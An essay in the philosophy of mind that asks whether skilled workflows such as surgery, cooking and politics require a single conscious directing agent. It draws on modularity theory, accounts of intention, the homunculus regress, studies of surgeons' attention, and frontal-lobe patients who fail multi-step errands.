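# Whether intelligence and skilled work require a unifying conscious agent

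## The argument that skill needs a directing mind

Surgery, politics and cooking all consist of many different steps towards an end, in which later steps depend on how earlier ones went. Work of this kind is a skilled workflow. Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, people who build machines disagree about what a system needs in order to carry one out. Many people assume that somebody has to be in charge, and that this somebody is a single conscious agent who knows what the work is for. The assumption seldom comes with an argument, but it can have one, in four steps:

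1. Generality: surgery and politics are not separate compartments of the mind. They are general procedures (look at the situation, plan, act, check, revise) that a person applies to a particular field.
2. Direction: a general procedure does not set its own goal. The same ability to plan will serve for removing a tumour or winning an election. So something has to set the goal, hold it while the work goes on and choose the next step. Call it a central source of intent.
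3. Unity: that source is one thing and not several.
4. Consciousness: that one thing is conscious.

If all four claims hold, skilled work requires a single conscious agent.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author, but individual steps resemble published claims. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on the economics of AI, comes close to the step from generality to unity. It argues that training many specialised systems makes little sense when one large model can absorb all their skills, though this is a point about cost and does not involve consciousness. Global workspace theory is the closest match for the last step. As Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* explains, the theory holds that the brain can run rehearsed tasks on autopilot but needs awareness for new or complicated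 ones.

### The four claims in a kitchen

A cook is making roast chicken, potatoes, beans and gravy for six people at seven o'clock. The chicken goes in first because it takes longest. The gravy has to wait for the chicken's juices. If the potatoes brown too fast, the cook turns the oven down, but then the chicken cooks more slowly and the beans have to start later.

Generality may be false of this cook. Perhaps she learned these four dishes, and the order in which they fit together, as fixed routines, and would be lost if asked for a fish curry. Even if she can manage an unfamiliar menu with the same planning she uses to move house, Direction can still fail. In a restaurant kitchen, the order ticket fixes the dish, a timer marks the moment to turn the chicken, and the look of the pan prompts the next move. The goal, the memory for the goal and the choice of the next step are in different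 places, and none of them controls the others.

A kitchen can have a central source of intent that is not unified. A couple who have cooked together for years may run the dinner jointly, with two teenagers peeling and washing up. The teenagers take direction from the couple, but the couple are two people who want the gravy made differently. Even when a single cook is in charge, she may not direct the work consciously. She may spend the whole hour listening to a friend talk about a divorce, and turn the oven down and move the potatoes without noticing that she has done so. She is conscious, but her consciousness may not be what directs the dinner.

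A defender of the argument can reply that somebody wrote the order ticket, that the couple agreed on a menu beforehand, and that the cook would drop the conversation at once if the pan caught fire. These are fair replies, but they change the claim. Requiring a conscious mind somewhere in the history of a task, or in reserve in case of trouble, is weaker than requiring one that runs the task. Much of the disagreement about real cases depends on which requirement a person means to defend.

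### Whether surgery could be a module

A module is a mental mechanism specialised for one job and partly closed off from the rest of the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor established the term in cognitive science with his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. He gave nine marks of a module, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) reviews. A module handles a narrow subject matter, operates automatically, and works in about half a second or less. The rest of the mind cannot access its intermediate stages, and its outputs are fairly simple. It has its own neural circuitry, its own pattern of breakdown and its own timetable of development in childhood. The ninth mark, which matters most to Fodor, is informational encapsulation, meaning that a module can use only its inputs and its own store of information. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in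 which two lines of equal length still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use what the viewer has learned.

Surgery comes nowhere near meeting these criteria, and politics is, if anything, further off. People learn surgery as adults, slowly and from teachers, and a surgeon deciding whether to continue an operation may draw on a blood result, a remark by the anaesthetist and something that went wrong two years ago.

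Fodor had a general reason to expect this. He held that perception and language are modular but that the central systems, which settle what to believe and do, are not. Anything a person knows might be relevant to settling a belief (Fodor's example was that botany could in principle constrain astronomy), and how well supported a hypothesis is depends on features of the whole body of belief, such as its simplicity. A module, with access only to its own store of information, could neither draw on everything the person knows nor assess those features. According to the encyclopedia, the argument is hard to resist as long as "module" keeps Fodor's meaning.

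Others changed the meaning of "module". Evolutionary psychologists put forward the massive modularity hypothesis, which holds that the whole mind is modular, including planning. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defended it at greatest length, dropped Fodor's strict encapsulation and held that modules may draw on some outside information, but not all of it. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, went further and treated functional specialisation as central to modularity. One argument for the hypothesis is that a mechanism that had to search everything a person knows would never finish, so every mechanism must be cut off from some of that knowledge. Richard Samuels replied that a mechanism could have access to all of it, as long as it didn't consult all of it. A second argument is that natural selection favours specialised devices because they solve recurrent problems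 faster. Samuels replied that a few general devices with a library of specialised programs might do just as well.

That last suggestion fits surgery, and it shows that the generality claim combines a weak claim with a much stronger one. The weak claim is that the mind has no surgery module. This is about as safe as any claim in the area, since even a believer in massive modularity has little reason to posit a module for so recent a practice, and would say that surgery recruits many older mechanisms. The strong claim is that a single general procedure accounts for most of the skill in both surgery and politics. This does not follow from the weak claim, because the skill might lie mostly in the library, with only a thin general procedure for looking things up in it, or in many older specialized mechanisms. The argument for a directing mind requires the strong claim but usually gets its plausibility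 from the weak one.

Fodor's central systems also don't support the direction claim, although the word "central" suggests otherwise. His thesis is that any piece of information in these systems can bear on any other. He did not add a part that sets goals and issues instructions. He was also pessimistic about explaining the central systems at all, and thought that the more global a process is, the less anybody understands it.

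### Goals, plans and the parts of an agent

The direction claim is about agents, and in a minimal sense an agent is a system that pursues goals by acting on what it takes to be true. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test for when to call something an agent. An observer treats the object as rational and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If the predictions are accurate, and more accurate than the observer could make by other means, the object is an agent for that observer, as a cat is and a country sometimes is.

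A system could pass the test with one director, several or none, because the test does not examine how an agent works inside. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, raised a related worry in a comment on the essay. He argued that success in the situations seen so far does not explain why the predictions should keep working in new ones, and that explaining this requires facts about the mechanism. His concern was the safety of AI systems, but the worry also applies to skilled workflows, which are full of situations nobody has met before. The direction claim is best read as an attempt to answer this worry by proposing that behaviour stays coherent when things go wrong *because* some part of the system holds the goal and adjusts everything else to it.

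Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author argue in *Decomposing agency* that the features people expect of an agent need not all belong to one part. They list four: goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan. A typical human being has all four, but existing arrangements already separate them. Someone who hires a planning adviser keeps the goal and acts on it, but gets the plan from the adviser. A management consultant supplies both the plan and an understanding of the situation. An employee who builds a website to a brief works out how to deal with problems, but may not know why the firm wanted a website. A publicly traded company, as a legal entity, has a goal but feels nothing, and its board of directors makes decisions on behalf of that goal.

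Their clearest examples here are a doctor who tries to respect a comatose patient's wishes and an executor who carries out a dead person's will. In both cases, the person who set the goal is not conscious while others pursue it. Setting a goal, holding it and choosing the next step are therefore separate jobs, but the direction claim treats them as one.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-author map possibilities and make no strong claim that fully separated agents would be easy to build or useful to have. Passing the relevant context from one part to another takes extra work, and some features may be hard to separate. A defender of the argument would also object that in nearly all the familiar examples, the separate parts are whole people. The executor did not choose the goal, but she is a conscious agent who understands it, holds it and picks her next step in the ordinary way. Dividing one agent's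 work among several complete agents does not show that the work could be done without any complete agent.

### Intention, with and without attention

A "source of intent" should be a source of intentions, and philosophers have two influential accounts of what those are.

In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) starts from the fact that people settle things in advance. An intention is a commitment that belongs to a plan, and the plan guides and coordinates later conduct in a way that wants and beliefs alone do not. Someone can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but *intending* both would be irrational because no workable plan could include them both. Plans are also partial. A cook who decides on Tuesday to roast a chicken on Saturday can leave the vegetables undecided, but her decision still commits her to buying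 a chicken and leads her to turn down an invitation that conflicts with the plan.

Bratman uses an example to show that a plan need not contain everything a person does on purpose. An ambidextrous player tries two video games at once, one with each hand. Each has a target that is hard to hit, and hitting either earns a reward, but the player knows that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. Trying for both is sensible because it raises the chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target by skill, he hits it intentionally. But if that means he intended to hit it, then by symmetry he also intended to hit the other, and he would be irrational in the same way as the basketball player. He isn't, so a person can do something intentionally without having intended that very thing, provided that he intended something suitably related, such as trying for each target. Hugh McCann objected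 that this multiplies states that are almost but not quite intentions. If Bratman is right, though, the cook can salt the water and shake the pan on purpose while intending only to get dinner on the table.

Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (second edition, 1963) that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the agent did not know he was doing it. Since one action has many descriptions, the question may apply under some of them and not others. Suppose a man pumps water into the cistern of a house, not knowing that the water is poisoned. He can give a reason for pumping but not for poisoning the household, so his action is intentional under the first description but not the second.

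Anscombe held that people know what they are doing without having to watch themselves do it. Michael Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia article also called *Intention*, retells her comparison between a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what goes into the basket. If list and basket differ, the detective corrects his own list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

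Whether either account requires conscious attention depends on which sense of "conscious" is meant, and there are at least two. The philosopher Ned Block, who drew the distinction, called a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when smelling burning potatoes. Information is access-conscious if it is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. The two usually occur together in healthy people, and philosophers disagree about whether one can occur without the other.

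Bratman's account requires neither sense from moment to moment. The cook's plan for Saturday is still in force while she sleeps on Wednesday night. It is an intention because she will keep to it unless something makes her reconsider, and because her later reasoning will take it as given. Some goal-directed activity may not even require an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), citing Bratman's own remarks on spontaneous action, questions whether an activity needs an intention to guide it just because it takes time or calls for a choice of means. An older edition of the encyclopedia's entry on action also places a spider's purposeful activity on a lower level than intentional action.

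Anscombe also requires the agent to know what he is doing. But according to the encyclopedia's entry on intention, this knowledge "need not involve conscious belief". A driver deep in conversation can say at once, if a passenger asks, that she is changing lanes to reach the exit. This ability looks much like access consciousness but not like attention, and the account does not mention what changing lanes feels like. So an argument from the nature of intention to the consciousness claim can show, at most, that the agent must be able to say what she is doing and why. Even this requirement will be hard to apply to a sleepwalker or a committee.

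"Unity" is ambiguous in a similar way. A subject has unity of consciousness when the experiences it has at one time belong to a single overall experience, as when the cook hears her friend and smells the chicken together. A system has unity of agency when its actions fit one coherent set of goals. A well-drilled kitchen brigade may have unity of agency even though its members' experiences don't form a single experience. A cook who half wants her dinner party to fail has one stream of experience but two sets of goals. Tim Bayne is the philosopher most associated with the unity of consciousness, and Christine Korsgaard with the unity of agency. Bratman gives a reason to expect unity of agency in anything that plans, since the need for coordination pushes a planner's intentions towards a single consistent whole. But he adds that plans coordinate "my activities with yours", so two people can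 share one consistent plan.

### The regress objection

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle objected to the idea of an inner director. He rejected the view that acting intelligently means first consulting the right rule in one's head and then acting on it. Consulting a rule is itself something a person can do well or stupidly. A cook, for example, may recall a sound rule about resting meat at a moment when it is no help. If every intelligent act got its intelligence from an earlier act of thought, that thought would need an earlier one too, and nobody could ever begin to act.

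Explaining skill by a skilled part runs into the same problem. Suppose the cook manages her four dishes because something inside her understands the dinner, watches its progress and decides what comes next. That inner part can then do everything the cook can do except the physical work, so its ability needs explaining as much as hers did. Explaining it by another skilled part would raise the same question again. Philosophers call this the homunculus regress, after the Latin for "little man". It also arises if skill consists of rules in the head, because something in the head has to read and use them, as a player reads and uses the rules of chess.

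Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, addressed the objection directly in *The World of Blocks*, a short section of his book *The Society of Mind*. In his example, a child piles up blocks under the control of a mental process he calls Builder. Builder relies on another process, Add, which uses others to find, grasp and move a block, and each of these relies on further processes. (Minsky calls such processes "agents", though they are far too simple to count as agents in the sense used above.) He writes that the theorist must check at every step that "none of our agents is, itself, intelligent", and must replace any agent that has a complicated job with a group of simpler ones. Otherwise the theory ends up like the nineteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Somebody watching Builder from outside would conclude that it knows how to build towers, but would find inside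 it only a few switches that turn one another on and off.

Dennett had given the same answer in the 1970s. He argued that little men in the head are harmless as long as each is stupider than the whole it helps to explain. An explanation can replace the person with a committee of narrow specialists, then replace each specialist with a smaller committee of duller ones, and so on. The regress ends when the jobs are so simple that a machine can do them.

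This reply shows that the regress can be avoided, but not that anyone has avoided it for a particular skill. Minsky acknowledges that to know which blocks are free to use, Find would have to "understand" the scene in terms of what it is trying to do, because it must not pull out a block that is holding up the tower. That requires a theory of how a machine could have a goal, which is what the direction claim is about. Fodor's pessimism also applies here. If deciding what to do can draw on anything a person knows, there may be no clean way to divide the process into simple parts with small jobs. Someone who accepts Fodor's case for generality therefore has some reason to doubt that Minsky's method will explain the mind's highest-level processes. Minsky's followers would say that nobody has shown human planning to be as open-ended as Fodor claimed.

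The regress objection applies to only one of the four claims, direction, and only to the version in which the director's own intelligence is supposed to explain the intelligence of the whole. It does not rule out a director simpler than the whole, such as Minsky's Builder, which sits at the top and starts the other parts. The objection does not affect the generality claim, and it does not affect the unity claim because two simple directors are no more or less regressive than one. Nor does it refute the consciousness claim, but the reply that a director can be simple removes a common motive for holding it. People naturally think of the director as conscious when they picture it as a small person who understands the work. If the director can be as simple as Builder, a defender of the consciousness claim has to name some job in a skilled workflow that only a conscious part could do.

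## Surgeons: how much of an operation is consciously directed

An experienced surgeon can tie a knot while talking about football, but someone still has to notice when a patient's anatomy is odd and the usual next cut would be a mistake. If skilled work includes a task that only a conscious part of the mind could do, noticing trouble and changing course is a good candidate. Researchers have observed surgeons doing this in operating rooms, which makes surgery a good place to study it.

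### Removing a gallbladder

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. Surgeons usually remove it by laparoscopic cholecystectomy, an operation through several small cuts. The surgeon pushes narrow tubes through the wall of the abdomen, passes a camera and long instruments down them, and works from a screen while an assistant holds the liver out of the way. The surgeon then clears fat and membrane from the neck of the gallbladder until only two structures still run into it: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety. Next, the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery, peels the gallbladder off the liver, takes it out in a bag, checks for bleeding and closes the cuts.

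The classic disaster is to mistake the main bile duct, which drains the liver, for the cystic duct and cut it. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a 2026 review, puts major bile duct injuries at about 0.15 to 0.36% of operations in large recent series. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (2003), Way, Stewart and colleagues used cognitive psychology to analyse 252 injuries. According to the 2026 review, a visual illusion was the main cause in 97% of them, and a lack of technical skill alone accounted for only a small minority.

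Madani, Watanabe and colleagues, in *Expert Intraoperative Judgment and Decision-Making* (2015), analysed the stage that leads up to the critical view. They interviewed ten surgeons with a median of 11 years in practice, studied nine operations and drew on 18 published sources. Of the 108 items in their list of what an expert does at this stage, 26 are actions, 35 concern awareness of the situation and 47 are decisions. They also listed 75 possible errors and traced 61 of them to faulty awareness, faulty decisions or both.

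The list does not show that three-quarters of this stage is conscious thought, because Madani and colleagues set out to map what experts think, and their method was likely to turn up thoughts. A check that a trainee makes deliberately may be no more than a glance for a consultant. When experts describe their own work, they also tend to leave out things they no longer have to think about, and watching them operate recovers only some of what they omit. The list is better evidence of where the operation can go wrong, which is mostly in how the surgeon interprets the anatomy and decides what to do.

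In a straightforward gallbladder removal, a surgeon who has done the operation several hundred times probably handles the instruments, places the clips and peels the gallbladder off the liver by habit. Deciding that the structure on the screen is the cystic duct takes attention. This division is rough and can shift. Peeling needs attention if there is unexpected bleeding, and after enough easy cases a surgeon may identify the duct by habit too.

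### Slowing down

Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010), in *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, studied how surgeons move between habit and effort. They interviewed 28 surgeons from several specialties at four teaching hospitals, for an hour each. Between 2007 and 2009 they also watched five surgeons who specialise in the liver, pancreas and bile ducts through 29 operations, 147 hours in all. They call the change from working automatically to working with effort "slowing down". The change is in the surgeon's attention, as Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) explains, and the hands may keep the same pace.

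The mildest form is fine-tuning, in which the surgeon deals with something minor without interrupting the operation or, sometimes, the conversation. A surgeon who needs to concentrate harder stops talking but lets the others carry on. HealthLeaders Media's *4 Signs of Surgeons' Inattention in the OR* (2010) quotes an example from the study. During an operation on the pancreas, with U2 playing, the surgeon noticed bleeding where a trainee had just cut the bile duct and dropped out of the conversation, while two juniors went on nodding to the music. If that isn't enough, the surgeon turns off the music or asks for quiet. In the most extreme form, the surgeon stops the operation. One surgeon saw unusual anatomy, put his hand in the way of the trainee who was cutting, and stood for a moment with his head back and his eyes shut. He told the researcher afterwards, only half joking, that he had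 been consulting a textbook on the ceiling.

*'Slowing down When You Should'* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010), a companion paper, covers what triggers these moments. Surgeons plan some of them before the operation, either because that type of operation always has a dangerous step or because the patient's scan looked abnormal. Others are responses to surprises, such as a tumour stuck to surrounding tissue. The planned moments involve intentions in Bratman's sense, since the surgeon commits in advance to being careful at a certain point. The responses to surprises are harder to explain, because the surgeon hasn't planned when to pay closer attention.

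Sometimes the surgeon never makes the change. Moulton and colleagues call this drifting, and they connect it with errors and near misses. In one case, a surgeon had carefully exposed an artery that lay in an unusual place. Half an hour later, after routine work and some chat with the trainee, the surgeon put an instrument around the bile duct, forgot about the artery and tied it off together with the duct. The surgeon knew about the artery and would no doubt have mentioned it if asked, but performed the usual step out of habit, without using that knowledge. Cases like this are the best support in the surgical literature for the consciousness claim, at least if "conscious" means access-conscious.

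Conversation does not always have this effect. In another operation, the surgeon was laughing at a resident's story when a large vein in the liver opened. The resident noticed nothing and kept talking. The surgeon stopped her at once, and had to stop her again when she resumed. One difference between the cases is that the blood was in plain view, whereas only someone who remembered the artery would have known it mattered. Perhaps an experienced surgeon can detect visible trouble with very little attention, and needs attention mainly to apply information that is not on the screen. Two anecdotes can't establish this, but it would explain why similar conversation was harmless in one operation and damaging in the other.

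Many of the surgeons denied that they ever worked automatically. According to Patient Safety Solutions, most objected to the word "autopilot" and said they always kept up some monitoring in the background. It is hard to know how far to believe them because, as Moulton and colleagues point out, an error is often the only sign that a surgeon has drifted. A surgeon who drifts for ten minutes without making an error may never find out. The researchers had also chosen surgeons with a reputation for excellent judgement, who are perhaps the least likely to drift and the most likely to resent the suggestion that they do.

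The study doesn't show that habit is the main cause of harm either. One surgeon told the researchers that bile duct injuries "always happen in easy gall bladders", when people are chatting. But *Prevention of bile duct injury* reports that surgeons cause more of these injuries in their early cases than in their later ones, which would be surprising if boredom were the chief danger. The illusion in the 252 injuries is a different kind of failure from drifting, since a surgeon can stare at the wrong duct with full attention. Hugh (2008), in *Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy Related Bile Duct Injury*, adds that surgeons can become fixed on a first interpretation and continue with a plan that no longer fits. In that case an intention is directing the operation, and the surgeon's persistence in it is part of the problem.

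Expert surgeons disagree about when to slow down. St-Martin (2014), in *Exploring a New Methodological Approach for Capturing the 'Slowing Down' Moments*, showed edited videos of six gallbladder removals to ten surgeons, who had each done more than 250 of these operations, and asked them to think aloud. Some moments worried nearly all of them, but the main finding was how much they differed. St-Martin also notes that some slowing-down moments may not be visible, as when a surgeon notices a dangerous structure and avoids it. An observer in the operating room would miss these moments, so the observations probably understate how often surgeons pay attention.

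### Operating while doing something else

Psychologists test whether a task is habitual by adding a second task that takes up attention. If the first task is habitual, people should do it as well as before and have enough attention left to do the second one well.

*Experienced surgeons can do more than one thing at a time* (2008) applies this test to 31 novices and nine experienced surgeons, some of them senior trainees. Everyone practised moving small objects between pegs with laparoscopic instruments until their scores levelled off, then did it again while answering addition questions. The experienced group scored 98 on the pegs without the sums and 97 with them, and their arithmetic did not get significantly worse. The novices also kept up their peg scores, but their arithmetic did get significantly worse. The paper concludes that the experienced surgeons, unlike the novices, had automated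 the skill.

The numbers are less clear than this. Rounded, *both* groups attempted one fewer sum per minute and got one fewer right. The drop is statistically significant in the group of 31 but not in the group of nine, which may be due more to group size than to expertise.

A later experiment had a different result. In *The effect of divided attention on novices and experts in laparoscopic task* (2015), 25 novices and nine expert surgeons did the peg task in silence and while responding to sounds. With the harder set of sounds, the novices took 171 seconds instead of 149 and made 127 errors instead of 96. But the experts responded correctly to fewer of the sounds, 68% against the novices' 80%. If the experts were doing the task by habit, they should have had more attention to spare for the sounds. A likely explanation is that they chose to ignore some of the sounds to concentrate on the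 pegs. If so, they protected the surgical task by directing their attention to it, not by doing it without attention.

*Redefining simulator proficiency using automaticity theory* (Stefanidis, Scerbo and colleagues, 2007) compared three expert surgeons with seven people who had trained on simulators but had never operated. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they sutured, but the experts did better on a visual task that they had to perform at the same time. The sample of experts is tiny, but if the result is right, two people can suture equally well with very different amounts of attention, and you can't tell from the stitches how much conscious direction went into them. Automatic skill may also make surgery safer. Physician's Weekly quotes Stefanidis as saying that people who kept training until the skill became automatic caused significantly fewer accidental injuries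 to nearby tissue than people who stopped once they were proficient.

Moving pegs involves no anatomy and no decision about whether to continue. InSight+ (2012), a medical news site, describes a test closer to real surgery, in which trainees removed a gallbladder on a virtual-reality simulator. They made major errors in eight of 18 procedures when researchers distracted and interrupted them, and in one of 18 when they weren't disturbed. According to OSU-Cascades, the university campus behind the study, the distractions came a little more often than in a normal operating room. A researcher on the study thought that older surgeons were "probably not immune" but had not tested them. Most of the brain-monitoring studies reviewed in *Neuromonitoring Correlates of Expertise Level in Surgical Performers* suggest that experts rely less than novices on the prefrontal cortex, an area that psychologists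 connect with a supervisory system for non-routine action. But the review also cites a study in which distraction significantly affected both experts and novices on a difficult, two-handed task.

These experiments all measure spare attention rather than awareness. A surgeon who does sums while working on a peg board can still see the pegs. So even a perfect score on both tasks would show only that she did not have to concentrate on her hands, and would leave open whether an unconscious system could do the same work.

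### Whether experts think as they act

Philosophers disagree about how to describe experts who work like this. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that people become skilled by gradually giving up rules and deliberation. Rousse and Scapini (2026) defend this model in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* and set out its stages. A novice follows explicit rules. A competent performer chooses a plan that organises the situation, like a cook who decides to have the cold salad ready before the hot pasta. For a proficient performer, the plan comes to mind without deliberation, but she still deliberates about how to carry it out. An expert in a familiar situation doesn't deliberate about either. As the Dreyfuses put it, "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works". If this is right, it is a problem for the direction claim, because the plan still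 organises the work but no part of the expert deliberately chooses it.

The *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic more than two thousand years old, contains a famous early version of this idea. A butcher named Ding carves oxen so easily that his knife is still sharp after nineteen years. He explains that he no longer looks with his eyes and lets his spirit find the gaps between the bones. But when he reaches a complicated joint, he becomes cautious, fixes his eyes on it and moves the knife very slowly, much as Moulton's surgeons slow down at difficult points in an operation. People who cite the story as an example of effortless skill sometimes leave this part out.

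Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, holds that experts often think about what they are doing as they do it, and that this usually helps. The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon had noted that the chess player Garry Kasparov played almost as well against several strong opponents at once as against one, with much less time for each move, and concluded that his strength came mostly from fast recognition. Montero replied that Kasparov's rating fell from 2750 to 2646 in those games, which she considered a substantial drop (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026, *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*). Other critics calculated that a drop that size would have moved the best player in the world to about 60th place.

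Vidulich and Tsang then made the comparison on a larger scale. They took 20 grandmasters who had played one another in two tournaments, one with about seven and a half seconds a move and the other with about three minutes, and had a computer compare each move with the best one available. Blunders made up 27% of moves in the fast games, up from 20% in the slow ones, and the average blunder gave up nearly one and a half pawns' worth of advantage, up from about one. They also studied 11 world championship matches, where fast moves were usually better than slow ones, presumably because champions move fast when the position is easy. Fast moves got much worse when less than five minutes remained on the clock. So even the best players need to deliberate, and part of their skill is knowing when. It is less certain how much of this applies to surgery, which, unlike chess, requires difficult work with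 the hands as well as good decisions.

Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain proposed a middle position in 2016, which they call meshed control. Habit controls most of the execution, while attention stays on strategy, such as the purpose of the current step and what comes next. Both operate at the same time. Someone driving fast on a winding road doesn't think about how to turn the wheel, but may think hard about the next bend.

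The surgical evidence fits meshed control best, although not by a wide margin. The strongest evidence for it is fine-tuning, in which the surgeon continues the routine while attending to it. Moulton and colleagues take this as a reason to reject the idea that automatic work is always effortless. Surgeons' own descriptions also fit. In *Do expert surgeons use mental skills to improve their surgical performance?*, an interview study, every surgeon routinely used techniques such as making action plans and managing attention. One first denied using any, then described a way of blocking out distractions and "flipping the switch" when scrubbing in. Drifting fits poorly with Montero's view as a description of skilled work, because it means that good surgeons do sometimes operate without thinking, but it supports her advice, because they regret it.

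Dreyfus's defenders can answer most of this. Rousse and Scapini say expert intuition includes an immediate sense that something has started to go wrong and needs deliberate thought. On that reading, a surgeon who stops at strange anatomy is behaving as the model predicts. Del Fabbro and Muller (2021), in *Skills, Scalpels and Robots*, describe surgery in a similar way, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey's view that habit runs until something blocks it and deliberation begins. The remaining disagreement is over whether the surgeon's background monitoring during uneventful stretches is a low level of conscious attention or part of the habit. Interviews are a poor way to find out, because asking people whether they were paying attention makes them think about it.

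Either answer weakens the claim that a conscious agent directs the whole operation. When the vein opened, the sight of blood drew the surgeon's attention away from the story without his first deciding to look for bleeding, so something other than a conscious decision prompted him to take charge. A defender of conscious direction can point to the planned moments, when the surgeon has decided beforehand where to be careful, and to the forgotten artery, where a little attention at the right time would have prevented the damage. These examples are good support for the weaker requirement, that a conscious mind be in reserve for certain points in an operation, but they give no reason to think it has to direct everything in between.

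### What carries over to other work

Even if attention directs the difficult parts of an operation, the argument still depends on the generality claim, and the evidence on how well expertise transfers casts doubt on that claim.

Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, collects much of this evidence. He cites work by Wanzel and colleagues according to which skill at a surgical task comes from practising that task and does not carry over even to similar ones. Van Sickle and colleagues tested surgeons on a virtual-reality simulator for laparoscopy. The surgeons' scores were related to how much time they had spent on that simulator, but not to their years in practice or the number of laparoscopic operations they had done. Changing tools can also limit how well skill carries over. Del Fabbro and Muller point out that a surgical robot's arms give no sense of touch, so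 operating with one takes different skills from open surgery, even though the surgeon has the same goal and knows the same anatomy.

Other fields show the same pattern. Air-traffic controllers keep track of many things at once at work, but in a 1960 study they were no better than other people at keeping track of shapes and colours. Skilled Tetris players are better than weaker players at mentally rotating Tetris pieces, but not other shapes. Experts can even be at a disadvantage. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the change generally hurt experts' play more than novices', and experienced accountants were slower than novices to apply a new tax law that had replaced a familiar one. Chess experts who had just solved four problems with the same trick missed a better solution to the fifth, though almost all of them found it when they saw the problem by itself. These findings also pose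 a problem for meshed control, because if experts' attention is free for strategy, they ought to cope well with a change of rules.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Experienced surgeons did poorly on a simulator, and Kilov cites a study in which simulator scores were poor predictors of performance on patients. He takes both results as signs that surgical skill is narrow, but they could equally be signs that the simulators leave out important parts of surgery. They also count against the peg and suturing experiments above, which assume that such tasks are relevant to operating. Kilov concedes that the bridge rules were arbitrary and that some skills, such as reading, do generalise. He suspects that skills become narrower as the demands on them increase.

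Poor transfer of expertise shows that a general procedure isn't enough for expert work, but it doesn't show whether such a procedure exists. Expertise would transfer poorly even if people used one general procedure for everything, because the procedure could only work with what they knew about the task. A surgeon running an election campaign would then plan, act and check just as she does in the operating room, and still lose, because she wouldn't know which voters to worry about or which ally was about to desert her.

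Planning and monitoring seem to occur in more than one field. *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations* found Moulton's phenomenon in radiologists too. A radiologist who saw something unexpected in an image, or didn't see something she had expected, would switch from near-automatic recognition to deliberate analysis. But none of the radiologists' moments was planned, as some of the surgeons' were, and the cues came from the scans and from what patients said. Being ready to stop when something looks wrong may be a general part of skilled work, but knowing what "wrong" looks like is specific to a field. The ten surgeons who watched the same videos and worried at different points suggest that it can differ even between people who do the same operation.

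A general ingredient may also be less general than it seems. Robert Kurzban and Clark Barrett, who made functional specialisation central to modularity, point out that a mechanism can take input on many subjects and still be specialised in function. A kitchen scale will take flour, fish or keys, but it only weighs them. Similarly, monitoring might be done by a mechanism that compares what happened with what should have happened, whether the subject is a bile duct or a budget. Such a mechanism would be domain-general in that many fields could use it, but it would do one narrow job and would not need to understand surgery, set goals or take charge of anything else.

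So the generality claim is partly true, but the true part gives little support to the next step of the argument. Surgeons probably share a few general abilities with politicians and cooks, but most of what makes them good surgeons is knowledge and practice that nobody else has. The shared abilities could belong to one directing system or to several small ones with nothing above them. Healthy experts provide little evidence about which is right, because their knowledge and planning always work together. Someone who had kept the knowledge but lost the ability to plan with it would be a more revealing case.

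## Patients with frontal-lobe damage: intact intelligence, failed errands

Some people keep their knowledge but lose much of the ability to plan with it. Two British neuropsychologists, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, described three of them in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991). Accidents had injured the front part of their brains, but they still scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Two also did well on a variety of tests that neuropsychologists use to detect frontal damage. Shallice and Burgess then sent all three patients shopping.

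The errands took place in a street near a London hospital. The patients had to buy things such as a brown loaf and a packet of pastilles, and find out what they needed to know to send a postcard. They carried a card listing a few simple rules to follow, such as spending as little money as possible. In a second test, they had to divide their time among six easy tasks. Neither test included a cue for when to move from one task to the next. All three patients had severe difficulty with both tests, and typically spent too long on one task.

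Shallice and Burgess ruled out that the patients had forgotten the instructions or didn't care about them. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind after a delay unless something in front of them prompted it. A loaf in a window may remind a shopper to buy bread, but nothing in the street shows that he has spent long enough on the postcard. Bratman's cook can stop thinking about Saturday's chicken because the plan will come back to her when it is time to shop. These patients still had the plan in memory, but it didn't come to mind when it was due.

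This is strong evidence for the direction claim. Each errand was easy, and the patients had the knowledge and language for all of them, so the workflow must depend on something besides the skills it uses. But the claim treats several functions as one, and of these the patients had lost only the ability to choose the next step at the right time. The researchers had set the goal, and the card listed the rules.

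Their good scores in the clinic may have depended on similar help. An examiner hands over one test at a time, explains it and says when to stop, so a patient can do well even if he can't direct himself.

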